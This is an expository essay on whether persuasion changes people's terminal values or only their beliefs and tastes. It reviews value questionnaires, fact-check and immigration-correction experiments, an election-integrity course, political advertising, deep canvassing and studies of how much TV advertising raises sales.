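# How far persuasion changes terminal values, compared with beliefs and tastes

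## Beliefs, tastes and terminal values, and how a change in each is measured

Persuasion is the attempt to use words, images or argument, rather than force or payment, to change what other people think, want or do. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied it for about a century, mostly by looking at changes in beliefs and tastes. A belief is something a person takes to be true about the world, such as that a vaccine is safe or that a tax will raise prices. A taste is a liking for a particular thing, such as a food, a brand or a style of music. It is much less clear whether persuasion also changes terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The answer would help show how far a government, a religious movement or an AI system trained to win approval could alter the people it deals with.

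Terminal values are difficult to study partly because researchers can't measure them directly from people's choices or questionnaire answers.

### Two meanings of "terminal value"

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, whether or not it is worth wanting. An instrumental value is something they want because they believe it leads to something else they want. Philosophers also use the term intrinsic value for the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*. Calling something intrinsically valuable is a claim about the thing, not about what a person wants.

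Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, illustrates the difference in the essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* with a sister who has flesh-eating pneumonia. Her sibling wants to give her penicillin because it should cure her, but would fight just as hard to keep it from her if it would kill her. The wish to save her life doesn't depend on beliefs about penicillin, so new information about the drug can reverse the wish to give it without changing the wish to save her. Many wants are of both kinds. People want friends for their own sake and also because friends help in a crisis, and if the help stopped, part of the want would remain.

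Psychologists use "terminal value" in a different sense. In 1973 the social psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end-state, is preferable to its opposite. His scheme, as described in *Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023), has 18 terminal values, which are desirable end-states such as self-respect and pleasure, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. Rokeach thought that everybody holds all 36 but that people rank them differently. Respondents to his survey rank short labels, such as "Equality (brotherhood, equal opportunity for all)", by their importance as guiding principles in life (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018, *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*).

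"Terminal" on this list means only that the item names an end-state. Someone might rank a comfortable life near the top because it would please their parents, which makes it instrumental in the philosopher's sense. People might also value honesty for its own sake, though Rokeach classed it as instrumental.

The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's list to produce the theory that most researchers now use. He treats values as desirable goals that hold across situations and vary in importance, and arranges them in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values are compatible. Security and tradition, for instance, both involve order and a reluctance to change. Values on opposite sides conflict, and Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and between tradition and hedonism as near-universal.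 The original circle had ten values and a 2012 revision has 19. The number is partly a matter of convenience because the circle is a continuum, which Hanel and colleagues compare to a colour spectrum that can be divided into few bands or many. They also report support for the structure in samples from more than 80 countries.

The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Researchers then usually subtract each respondent's own average from every score to get the person's value priorities, meaning the importance of each value relative to the others. Surveys used to infer values from questions about religion, politics, morality and work, as the European Social Survey (2023) notes in its case for a dedicated values scale. Schwartz's questionnaire improves on this practice because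 such questions record attitudes, which are favourable or unfavourable evaluations of a particular object, person or policy. An attitude can rest on beliefs, tastes and values together, so a change in attitude doesn't show which of them changed.

These questionnaires measure values in the psychologist's sense. They are only indirect evidence about terminal values in the philosopher's sense, because respondents report how much something matters to them, not why. A person could score high on security because they want safety for its own sake or because danger is bad for their business.

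### One choice, several explanations

Choices have a similar weakness, which some arithmetic makes visible. Suppose a person decides whether to give up beef by comparing two quantities:

(weight on animal welfare × suffering they think it prevents) − (weight on pleasure × liking for beef)

The two weights stand for terminal values, the estimate of suffering is a belief, and the liking for beef is a taste. The score starts at 2 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −2, which is negative, so the person keeps eating beef. Then a friend argues with them about cattle farming, and they stop eating beef. The argument may have doubled their estimate of the suffering from 3 to 6, reduced their liking for beef from 2 to 0.5, or made them care twice as much about animals, raising that weight from 2 to 4. Any one of these changes brings the score to +4.

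An observer who sees only the empty plate cannot tell them apart. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, states the general principle that preferences determine choice only together with expectations. One observed choice is therefore not enough to identify the four unknowns here.

A second case helps if the value is the only thing it shares with the first. Suppose the same person is also voting on a ban on cages for laying hens, which the friend never mentioned. They think the ban would prevent 1 unit of suffering and count the higher price of eggs as a cost of 3, so the ban's starting score is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1.

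| What the friend changed | Giving up beef | Ban on hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 × 3 − 4 × 2 = −2 | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 |
| Belief about cattle (3 to 6) | 2 × 6 − 4 × 2 = +4 | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 |
| Taste for beef (2 to 0.5) | 2 × 3 − 4 × 0.5 = +4 | 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 |
| Weight on animal welfare (2 to 4) | 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = +4 | 4 × 1 − 3 = +1 |

Only the changed weight turns the vote.

This method can mistake a change in a broad belief for a change in a value, and it can miss a small change in a value. If the friend convinced the person that farm animals in general feel more pain than the person had thought, the estimate for hens might rise from 1 to 2 as well, and 2 × 2 − 3 also comes to +1. If instead the weight rises only from 2 to 2.7, the beef score rises to +0.1 and the person gives up beef, but the hen score reaches only −0.3 and the vote stays the same. Ratings on a scale would pick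 up the rise in the hen score that a yes-or-no choice misses.

An experiment by Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019), in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, shows that a difference in belief alone can reverse the relation between a value and an attitude. They measured the values of 1,724 people and then gave them short stories to judge. In one story, an immigrant applied for a job in IT. Participants were randomly assigned to read either that the applicant had suffered discrimination or that a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment, so the two groups did not differ systematically in their values. Each extra point on the value of equality and justice for all went with a rise of 0.46 points, on a seven-point scale, in attitude to hiring him among people told of the discrimination, and a fall of 0.32 points among those told of the accusation.

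Leaving a belief out of a study's materials also doesn't stop participants from holding it. In that study, some participants in the comparison groups read a story about sharing a car with a stranger that said nothing about how the driver drove, only that most of his reviews were good and several were bad. The more they valued their own safety, the less they liked the idea, apparently because they already thought such rides were dangerous.

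### Three tests for a change of value

The example raises three questions that apply to every kind of evidence about persuasion, from a ten-minute experiment to a decade in a closed sect.

*Does the change last?* Steinert discusses priming, in which a cue brings an idea to mind without the person noticing and briefly makes them judge a related value to be more important. Events can have a similar effect on whole groups. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Finnish students briefly gave more importance to security and less to openness to change. A change that is still there months later is probably more than a mood, but it may be a change in belief, since people can also remember a new fact for months.

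*Does it transfer?* A change transfers when it spreads from the case that somebody argued about to cases that nobody mentioned, such as the hen cages. Schwartz's circle adds a more detailed prediction. Steinert reports that when one value gains importance, its neighbours on the circle tend to gain too, and the opposite values tend to lose. A respondent who is only repeating the researcher's favourite word has no obvious reason to produce that pattern. However, the scoring can produce part of it. If someone moves equality from tenth place to third on Rokeach's list, seven other values each drop a place, even if the person cares about them as much as before. Subtracting a respondent's average from each score has a similar effect. Some losses are therefore automatic, and the informative result is that they fall mainly on the values opposite the one that gained.

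*Does the person give something up for it?* Giving up money, time, comfort or the good opinion of friends is harder to fake than ticking a box. This test separates what people hold from what they only say, but it cannot separate values from beliefs, since the person who doubled their estimate of cattle suffering also gave up a food they liked. Someone who refuses to give anything up may still have changed. Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that values do not affect behaviour strongly, because many other, more immediate things, such as habit or money, also shape what people do.

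A change that passes all three tests is a good candidate for a change of terminal value, but a change of belief could pass them too. A new and general belief about animal pain, for example, could last, extend to hens and pigs, and lead a person to give up their favourite meals. A researcher therefore also has to ask people what they now believe.

### How measurements mislead

Participants often work out what a study is for. Someone who has just read an essay in praise of equality, and is then asked how important equality is, can guess which answer the researcher would like. Many people will give that answer, out of politeness or a wish to look good. Adding a comparison group that reads an essay on another subject does not solve this problem, because its members get no hint about which answer on equality the researcher wants. It helps more to ask the question weeks later, in a survey that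 seems to come from someone else, or to give people a chance to act on the value in private at their own expense.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice because it happens even when everyone answers honestly. Any single score depends partly on chance, such as a bad night's sleep or a misread question. People with extreme first scores were, on average, pushed in that direction by chance, so their second scores tend to be closer to the average. Suppose the average on a six-point scale is 4 and scores from two sittings correlate at 0.7. A researcher selects people who scored 2, because they have the most room to improve, and gives them a course on the value in question. Even if the course does nothing, their expected second score is 4 + 0.7 × (2 − 4) = 2.6, a gain of 0.6 points. Researchers usually express such gains as an effect size, Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided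 by the standard deviation; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the useless course would appear to have an effect size of 0.6.

The remedy is a comparison group that does not take the course but is selected in the same way and measured at the same times. The illusory change is larger when scores are less consistent from one sitting to the next, and value questionnaires vary a good deal in quality. Hanel and colleagues gave seven of them to 271 students and left four, including Rokeach's, out of their main analysis because the reliability was too low.

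Persuasion can also change what a value word means to someone, which can be mistaken for a change in how much they care about the value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that for most of history people saw the unequal position of women as natural, and that it became a matter of equality only through the arguments of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Suppose a man has always rated equality 5 out of 6 and thought of it as fair treatment in court, and somebody persuades him that it covers wages too. His rating may stay at 5 while his opinion on equal pay reverses, and an observer who looked only at the opinion would wrongly conclude that he had come to care more about equality. His rating might also rise to 6 because the word now includes something he already cared about, and the questionnaire would then wrongly suggest that his values had changed. Meanings also vary between countries.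 In research that Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite, saving water was a typical example of caring for the environment in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, while choosing greener transport was typical in the United Kingdom but not in Brazil. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people to judge concrete cases, as well as rate the abstract word, before and after the persuasion.

### Can a terminal value change at all?

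All of this assumes that terminal values can change, which some people deny. They hold that arguments can change only instrumental values, which are things a person wants because of something they believe. The argument changes the belief, but not what the person ultimately wants. On this view, someone who seems to give up an ultimate aim was either confused about what their ultimate aims were or had a deeper one about how their other aims should develop.

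The opposing view is that people's terminal values are incomplete. Most people, for example, have never asked themselves how much the suffering of fish matters, and they may form a settled answer only after someone makes the case to them. Supporters of this view regard such changes as real, and some also ask which of them are legitimate.

The denial that argument changes terminal values is partly right, because much of what looks like a change of values is a change of belief, as the story of the job applicant shows. It is a good habit to look for the belief first. But if "terminal" means "immune to argument", the denial is true by definition and is consistent with anything people do after an argument. If a convert leaves their family and gives away their savings, a defender of the denial can say that family and savings were only instrumental to a deeper aim. If that aim seems to change too,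 it can also be called instrumental, unless somebody can say what it is before the argument takes place.

The denial also conflates two ways in which information can change what a person wants. It can give them a reason to stop wanting something, as when they learn that penicillin will not work. It can also change a want without giving a reason. News of a friend's death may end someone's love of parties without showing that parties fail to serve some further goal. Losing a want after hearing news therefore does not show that the want was instrumental.

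Economists have developed the fullest version of the fixed-wants position. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain changed choices by changes in prices, incomes and knowledge. "Tastes" in their sense covers everything a person ultimately wants, including terminal values. Their main device is to treat people as wanting "commodities", which are more basic than goods and which people produce for themselves from goods, time and skill. In their account, a person who hears a lot of good music listens to more of it later because practice has reduced the time and effort needed to appreciate it, while the underlying wish for that appreciation has stayed the same.

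Stigler and Becker explain advertising in a similar way. Suppose a pair of shoes costs 100 and the buyer thinks it yields one unit of social distinction. A campaign convinces them, rightly or wrongly, that it yields 1.25 units. Distinction now costs them 100 / 1.25 = 80 a unit, so they are willing to buy more of it through shoes. On this account, the apparent change in taste is a change in belief about what shoes do. Stigler and Becker also argue that the young adapt to a changed society faster than the old because they have more years in which to benefit from new skills, and not necessarily because their wants are more flexible.

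This is ingenious and often a useful discipline, but it is weak evidence that wants never change. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and they defend it by how much it explains. With enough freedom to invent hidden commodities, one can explain nearly anything, including the vote on hen cages. Perhaps the person always wanted to be admired, and has learned that their friends admire people who are kind to animals. That explanation can at least be tested, because if it is right, the kindness should fade when nobody is looking. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, used Stigler and Becker's framework in a randomized experiment on risk-taking, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people, which counts against the other half of the thesis, that people want much the same things.

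It seems better to define a terminal value as something a person wants for its own sake, and to leave open how easily it changes. Rokeach included "enduring" in his definition, but he also ran experiments meant to change people's values, so he cannot have meant "fixed". The remaining claim, which could be false, is that the same amount of persuasion changes terminal values less than it changes beliefs and tastes. There are reasons to expect either result. Steinert reports that people tend to see their own values as stable and that questioning them is uncomfortable, which suggests that values resist persuasion. But he also cites the idea that values are like truisms, which people rarely question, and a conviction that someone has never had to defend may weaken quickly when challenged.

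In the beef example, suppose an evening's argument raised people's estimates of cattle suffering by half a standard deviation. The claim would hold if their concern for animals, measured by their views on hens and pigs and by private donations a year later, rose by a tenth of a standard deviation. It would fail if both rose by about the same amount.

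## Experiments with factual corrections and political messages

Researchers can compare changes in belief with changes in what people care about by giving people a single message and then asking about both. Political scientists have often done this with fact-checks, short articles in which journalists compare a politician's claim with the evidence. Participants report what they believe about the claim and what they think of the politician. Their opinion of the politician is an attitude, so these experiments don't measure terminal values directly, but they do show how much a change in belief affects people's likes and dislikes.

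### Fact-checks of politicians

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, describes two experiments from the 2016 US presidential campaign. The first used Donald Trump's speech accepting the Republican nomination, which described an America with rising crime. Some participants read a news story about the speech, and others read the same story with a paragraph citing official figures that showed a long fall in violent crime. Two more groups read the story with the figures and a reply from Trump's campaign chairman, who rejected the figures and, in one version, suggested that the FBI could not be trusted. A comparison group read about birdwatching.

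The fact-check changed beliefs about crime, even among Trump's supporters. In one of the two samples, their average answer on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the largest increase in crime, was 4.17 without the correction and 3.31 with it. The average was 3.62 when the chairman's denial followed the correction and 3.65 when his attack on the FBI was added, both still below the uncorrected average. Although supporters' beliefs moved towards the federal crime statistics, they rated those statistics as less accurate after seeing them in a fact-check.

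Their opinion of Trump hardly changed. The fact-check lowered it by 0.10 points on a five-point scale in one sample and 0.21 in the other, compared with the uncorrected story, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error for the second estimate runs from a fall of nearly half a point to a slight rise, so opinion in that sample may have fallen somewhat. Even a fall of half a point would be about half as large as the change in belief in the same sample.

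Nyhan and colleagues ran the second experiment on the night of the first presidential debate. Participants read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and a random half then read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction moved Trump's supporters 0.54 points towards the facts on a five-point scale, and Clinton's supporters 0.34 points. Five days later, the supporters who had seen the correction were less likely to think that Trump had won the debate, but the researchers found no effect on how they rated him or how they planned to vote. Some of the new belief may have faded by then. The first experiment avoids this problem because participants answered the questions about the facts and about Trump in one sitting.

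Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in the last two months of the 2020 campaign. They ran eight experiments with 17,681 people, testing 21 pieces of misinformation then in circulation. For each topic, participants saw nothing, the false claim alone, or the claim followed by a PolitiFact fact-check. On 100-point scales, the false claims raised belief by an average of 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered it by 10.5 points, while attitudes to the people and groups in the claims, such as the judge Amy Coney Barrett, moved by less than half a point.

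The changes in belief also weakened over time. About 66% of the initial effect remained after a week, and about 50% after more than two weeks.

In these experiments, beliefs moved at least twenty times as many scale points as attitudes did. That ratio does not by itself show that people resisted changing their attitudes, because an opinion of a politician depends on many things, including party, manner, record and policies. If the opinion were a simple average of twenty considerations, each scored out of 100, a correction that shifted one of them by 10.5 points would move the opinion by 10.5 / 20, or about half a point, even in someone who offered no resistance. A better test of resistance would use an attitude that depends heavily on the fact in question.

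### Corrected figures about immigration

People who overestimate the number of immigrants also tend to be more hostile to immigration. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether the overestimate causes the hostility in seven survey experiments over 11 years. In one experiment, as Sides reported on the politics website Good Authority, people's estimates of the foreign-born share of the population fell by 6 percentage points when they read the true figure, and by 11 when the researchers explicitly corrected their guess. Correcting the estimates did not consistently make people less hostile to immigration.

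An earlier version of the work, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016), reports conflicting results, so a single experiment could easily have misled. In 2006, people who guessed and were then corrected were 0.24 points more in favour of restricting immigration, on a five-point scale, than people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the true figure were 0.29 points less in favour. Two experiments in 2010 gave a combined difference of 0.10 points, which chance could easily explain.

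Perhaps most opponents of immigration object to something other than the number of immigrants. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, in *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants*, gave Americans five corrected statistics instead of one: the share of immigrants in the population, the share who are undocumented, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English. In a first sample of 1,193 people, the corrections changed beliefs about crime, work and language. They also made people less likely to agree that immigration had brought the country more disadvantages than advantages, by 0.14 standard deviations, and raised support for admitting more legal immigrants by 0.13 standard deviations. They had no significant effect on views about deportation or on signatures to a real petition for more residence permits. An index of all the policy questions did not change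 for the average participant, but it did change among Republicans when the researchers pooled this sample with a second one.

Grigorieff and colleagues also told participants that one in ten would receive $10, and asked how much of it they would give to a charity that supports immigrants. The statistics had no clear effect on donations in the first sample, but in the second, of 802 people, they raised donations by 42 cents, or 0.22 standard deviations. Four weeks later, the effects on beliefs about immigrants in the second sample were still about 0.2 standard deviations.

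Some of these changes lasted a month, and some people gave up money. Yet the researchers had supplied only facts, and an unemployment rate is not a reason to care more about strangers for their own sake. The simplest explanation is that participants already wanted newcomers to work, obey the law and learn English, and found out that more of them did so than they had thought. *Immigration is difficult* fits this explanation, because it suggests that explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally is a more promising way to change policy views than disputing beliefs about immigrants' numbers or effects.

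### When an attitude rests almost wholly on a fact

Confidence in an election rests almost entirely on one factual belief, that officials count votes honestly. Bailard, Porter and Gross (2022), in *Fact-checking Trump's election lies can improve confidence in U.S. elections*, ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans in October 2020. A randomly chosen group saw six PolitiFact articles and had to spend at least 30 seconds on each. The articles raised confidence by 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was 0.06 among strong Democrats and 0.02 among independents, while strong Republicans' confidence did not change. The researchers found no effect on turnout.

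This is still a small change, and it did not appear in the group whose candidate had made the false claims. Either Republicans were resisting the facts, or six articles were too few. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested the second possibility with a far stronger treatment in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*. In the four days before the 2024 election, they assigned 871 conservative Republicans to study either election security or the three branches of government. The election course had about 24 units, on subjects such as voting by non-citizens, and corrected false claims from both parties. Participants in both groups could question an AI tutor and earned bonuses for correct quiz answers, but not for changing their opinions.

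General confidence in US elections rose by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the other group, an effect size of 0.64, and confidence in the 2020 election rose by 10.9 points, an effect size of 0.71. Expectations for the coming election, which the course never discussed, improved by 8.5 points. Two weeks later, the gains in general confidence and confidence in the 2020 election had shrunk to 3.6 and 3.4 points. Stagnaro and colleagues counted everyone who did not return as having gone back to their original view, which may understate the lasting effect. But they had also excluded people who did not want to take a long study, so the remaining participants may have been more open to information than most Republicans. Trump's victory came between the two surveys and could have changed confidence in both groups.

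So a strong enough correction does change an attitude that rests on the corrected fact. But here the attitude is hardly separate from the belief, since most of the questions were about how often illegal voting occurs or whether fraud decided the 2020 result. A participant could have cared equally about fair elections before and after the course, and changed only their opinion about whether the country had them.

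The change was very largely one of belief, but it passed two of the tests for a change of value, because part of it lasted two weeks and it transferred to the coming election. The experiment also suggests that evidence can change convictions tied to a group's identity. Chatbots have also changed political views and beliefs in conspiracies with factual arguments.

### Political advertising and campaign contact

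Most political messages are much shorter than Stagnaro's course and compete with much else. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people between March and November 2016. In each experiment, some participants watched one or two of the advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

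A small average effect could hide large effects that cancel out, for example if an advertisement won over Democrats and annoyed Republicans. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck compared effects between parties, between attack and promotional advertisements, and between contested and safe states, and found little difference. Their results also show how selective publication could mislead readers. The largest positive weekly estimate was 0.43 points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, so publishing only that week's result would have made advertising seem almost nine times as powerful as it was on average.

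Campaigns' own tests give similar figures. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement changed voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. In an evenly divided electorate the standard deviation of a vote is 50 points, so even the largest of these effects is only about 0.05 standard deviations. The effect may have been smallest in the presidential race because voters already knew a lot about the two candidates, which would fit the view that advertisements work largely by supplying information.

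All these figures come from people who answered questions right after watching. Outside such surveys, the effects are even smaller. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. According to Mother Jones, contact made months before the vote sometimes had an effect, but it had worn off by Election Day. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found only a small effect on vote share in a field experiment with advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times.

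There are exceptions. Working America, a group that canvasses voters at home, ran experiments early in the campaign to find persuadable voters, and those voters stayed persuadable until Election Day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition.

None of these experiments measured values, and a person's values can change slightly without changing their vote, as with the hen cages. But a large change in values would probably lead someone to judge at least some candidates differently. If thirty-second advertisements regularly changed what people want for its own sake, their effects on favourability would probably be larger than 0.05.

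### Careful thought and lasting change

The contrast between a short advertisement and a long paid course fits the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who have both the motivation and the ability to do this weigh the message's arguments, and only strong ones persuade them. People who lack either rely on cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many reasons there seem to be. Petty and Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion. Motivation depends heavily on personal involvement, which *On or off topic*, a study of targeted political advertisements, also treats as central to the model.

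In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman asked university students to consider a proposed compulsory final examination. Some students learned that it might begin the following year and so affect them, while others learned that it would begin in ten years. The quality of the arguments mattered more to the first group, and the expertise of the supposed source mattered more to the second.

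The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and guide behaviour more reliably. This is because a person who has thought an argument through has connected it to other things they know, and can reconstruct the conclusion later. Someone who remembers only that an expert was in favour has no reason left for the attitude once they forget the expert.

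The fact-check experiments support part of this account. In the 2020 experiments, corrections worked better on people who enjoy thinking and on those who scored well on a test of reflective reasoning. These people also spent longer reading the fact-checks, and Coppock, Gross and colleagues think attention explains the difference better than ability does. In the election course, participants who scored higher on the final quiz gained more confidence in elections, though how much they learned was not randomly assigned.

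The prediction about durability fits these results less well. After two weeks, the long election course retained a little over a third of its initial effect, while the short fact-checks of 2020 retained about half after a similar time. The comparison is rough, because the studies differed in their outcomes, participants and treatment of missing answers, but it suggests that effort can make the initial change bigger without making it fade more slowly.

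Even if attitudes formed through the central route do last longer, that would be little evidence of a change in terminal values. People who weigh an argument carefully usually judge it by what they already care about, so the resulting attitudes may last because they fit those existing values better.

### Moral reframing and deep canvassing

In moral reframing, the persuader keeps the policy the same but argues for it by appealing to a value the listener already holds, even if the persuader does not share that value. For example, an environmentalist who usually talks about harm to nature might talk to a conservative about keeping the country's air and water pure.

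Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tried this in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). When they argued for protecting the environment in terms of purity, the usual difference between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared. Attitudes changed because the message connected the policy to something conservatives already valued. In terms of the beef example, it changed a belief about what the policy would achieve without changing the weights. So a successful reframing is weak evidence that values can change, and decent evidence that a persuader often doesn't need to change them.

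Deep canvassing is harder to classify. Ordinary canvassers recite reasons to support a candidate or a law, while deep canvassers ask voters about their own experiences, listen without judging, and tell a story in return. A canvasser trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people might ask about a time when others judged the voter for being different, then whether that experience helps them understand what transgender people go through.

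*Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, tested the method in Florida with 56 canvassers and 501 voters. A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months, by more than the average fall in homophobia among Americans between 1998 and 2012. Their later experiments with 6,869 voters, reported in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), found smaller effects. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, conversations with only arguments had no effect, while otherwise identical conversations that also included an exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

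An effect of 0.08 is well below what researchers call small, but it lasted unusually long. It is also striking because the same two researchers found that ordinary campaign contact had an average effect of zero, though that was on people's choice between two candidates, not their attitudes to a group of people.

The voters may have come to care more about strangers, which would be a change in terminal values. Or they may have cared about fairness all along and noticed for the first time that it applied to this group. The method seems better suited to the second, since the canvasser starts from an injury that the voter already resents. Testing whether the effect extends to the same voters' views of other groups, such as prisoners or people with a mental illness, could help to separate the two explanations.

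### How values affect factual beliefs

Values can also influence beliefs. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people may dislike immigration for other reasons and then give a high estimate of the number of immigrants because it suits their opinion. That would explain why correcting the estimate did so little.

Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether merely thinking about a value changes people's factual beliefs, without giving them any new information. In January 2020 they asked 760 Americans how likely six factual statements were to be true, for example that animals feel less pain than humans. A random half first said how far they agreed with six moral statements on the same subjects, for example that it is wrong to eat animals.

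Considering the moral statements first did not change people's factual beliefs on average. But people on the left and the right moved in opposite directions, each towards the beliefs common in their own camp. The gap between the two sides was about 0.27 points on a five-point scale among those who answered only the factual questions, and about 0.47 points among those who considered the moral statements first. People who knew they would soon have to choose between giving money to a charity and keeping it did not adjust their beliefs to justify keeping it.

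Barron and colleagues predicted a wider gap before collecting the data, but they did not specify in advance the regression they used to find it, so the result needs repeating. It's also unclear whether values caused the gap. The moral questions were all politically contested and may have reminded people which side they were on, so party loyalty could have caused it instead, though party loyalty may itself reshape values over the years. Reported beliefs changed, but the researchers found no substantial effect on what people gave to related charities.

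If the result holds, it complicates the advice to ask people about their beliefs whenever their values seem to have changed. Rating the importance of animal welfare may itself lead participants to give a higher estimate of animal pain. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that a new belief about pain explained the change in values. Asking about facts first could cause the opposite problem, so it is safer to randomize the order of the two sets of questions and check whether the order affects the answers.

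## Advertising and the shaping of tastes

Political advertisements may have small effects partly because most voters have already chosen a side. Commercial advertising ought to have a better chance of changing what people like. Few people feel as strongly about shampoo, for example, and they buy it several times a year and lose little by trying another brand. American companies seem to agree, since they spent $66 billion on television advertising in 2019.

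### How much advertising raises sales

Economists express the effect of advertising as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. With an elasticity of 0.1, 10% more advertising raises sales by about 1%. A short-term elasticity includes only sales in the same period as the advertising, while a long-term elasticity also includes later sales.

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the long-run elasticities of sales with respect to advertising for 288 established brands of packaged goods. They matched weekly sales in 12,671 American stores from 2010 to 2014 with records of television advertising in each area. Their main model assumes that an advertisement loses a tenth of its remaining effect every week, so half is left after six or seven weeks, and it ignores any effect after a year.

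The main difficulty is that companies choose where and when to advertise. A maker of ice cream advertises most in summer and in hot cities, where people would buy more ice cream anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of the advertisements. Shapiro and colleagues therefore compared each store with itself, allowing for the season, for national changes from month to month, and for competitors' prices and advertising. The remaining variation comes from weeks in which an area had more or less of a brand's advertising than usual. Much of it is probably accidental, because companies buy as much as 80% of stations' advertising time well in advance, often in bulk. If they want more later, they have to take what is left, which may be cheap in one city and sold out in another.

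These adjustments lowered the mean elasticity from 0.042 to 0.023, and the median from 0.030 to 0.014. About two thirds of the 288 estimates were not statistically distinguishable from zero, 26% were clearly positive and 7% were clearly negative. The researchers also compared counties on either side of a border between two television markets, where neighbours see different amounts of advertising, and got almost the same results. A shortage of data doesn't explain the many null results, because the mean was even lower, about 0.010, among brands with enough data to give at least an even chance of detecting an elasticity of 0.05.

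Suppose a brand sells a million units a year and permanently doubles its advertising. With an elasticity of 0.023, it would sell about 16,000 more units (2^0.023 ≈ 1.016). With the median elasticity of 0.014, it would sell about 10,000 more. These figures are approximate because the model assumes that every doubling has the same proportional effect. A doubling is also far outside what the researchers observed, since after the adjustments a typical brand's accumulated advertising varied by only about 3% of its average. The average price elasticity in the same models is about −1.6, so cutting the price by 1% would raise sales by about as much as doubling the advertising.

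The size of advertising budgets is poor evidence that advertising is powerful. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that for more than 80% of the brands they studied, the advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned. They suggest that managers may have career reasons not to find this out, or may have relied on studies that overstate advertising's effects.

### Why older estimates were higher

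In the 1980s, researchers could send different commercials to different households in the same town over a split cable system and record what each household bought. Lodish and colleagues (1995), in *How TV Advertising Works*, analysed 389 of these experiments. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05, about twice the mean that Shapiro and colleagues found. Targeting can't explain the higher figure, because households were randomly assigned to see different advertisements.

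Shapiro and colleagues think that television advertising may have become less effective since then. However, Hu, Hayati and colleagues report in *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests* that cable tests up to 2003 suggested advertising for established products became more effective after the mid-1990s. Any decline may have come later, or the two methods may give somewhat different results.

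Reviews of published research gave much higher figures. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011) combined 872 short-term estimates and found an average of 0.12, down from 0.22 in a 1984 review. Average long-run elasticities in such reviews exceeded 0.15. Many of the underlying studies used ordinary sales records and may not have fully separated the effect of advertising from that of targeting. Selective publication probably also inflated the averages.

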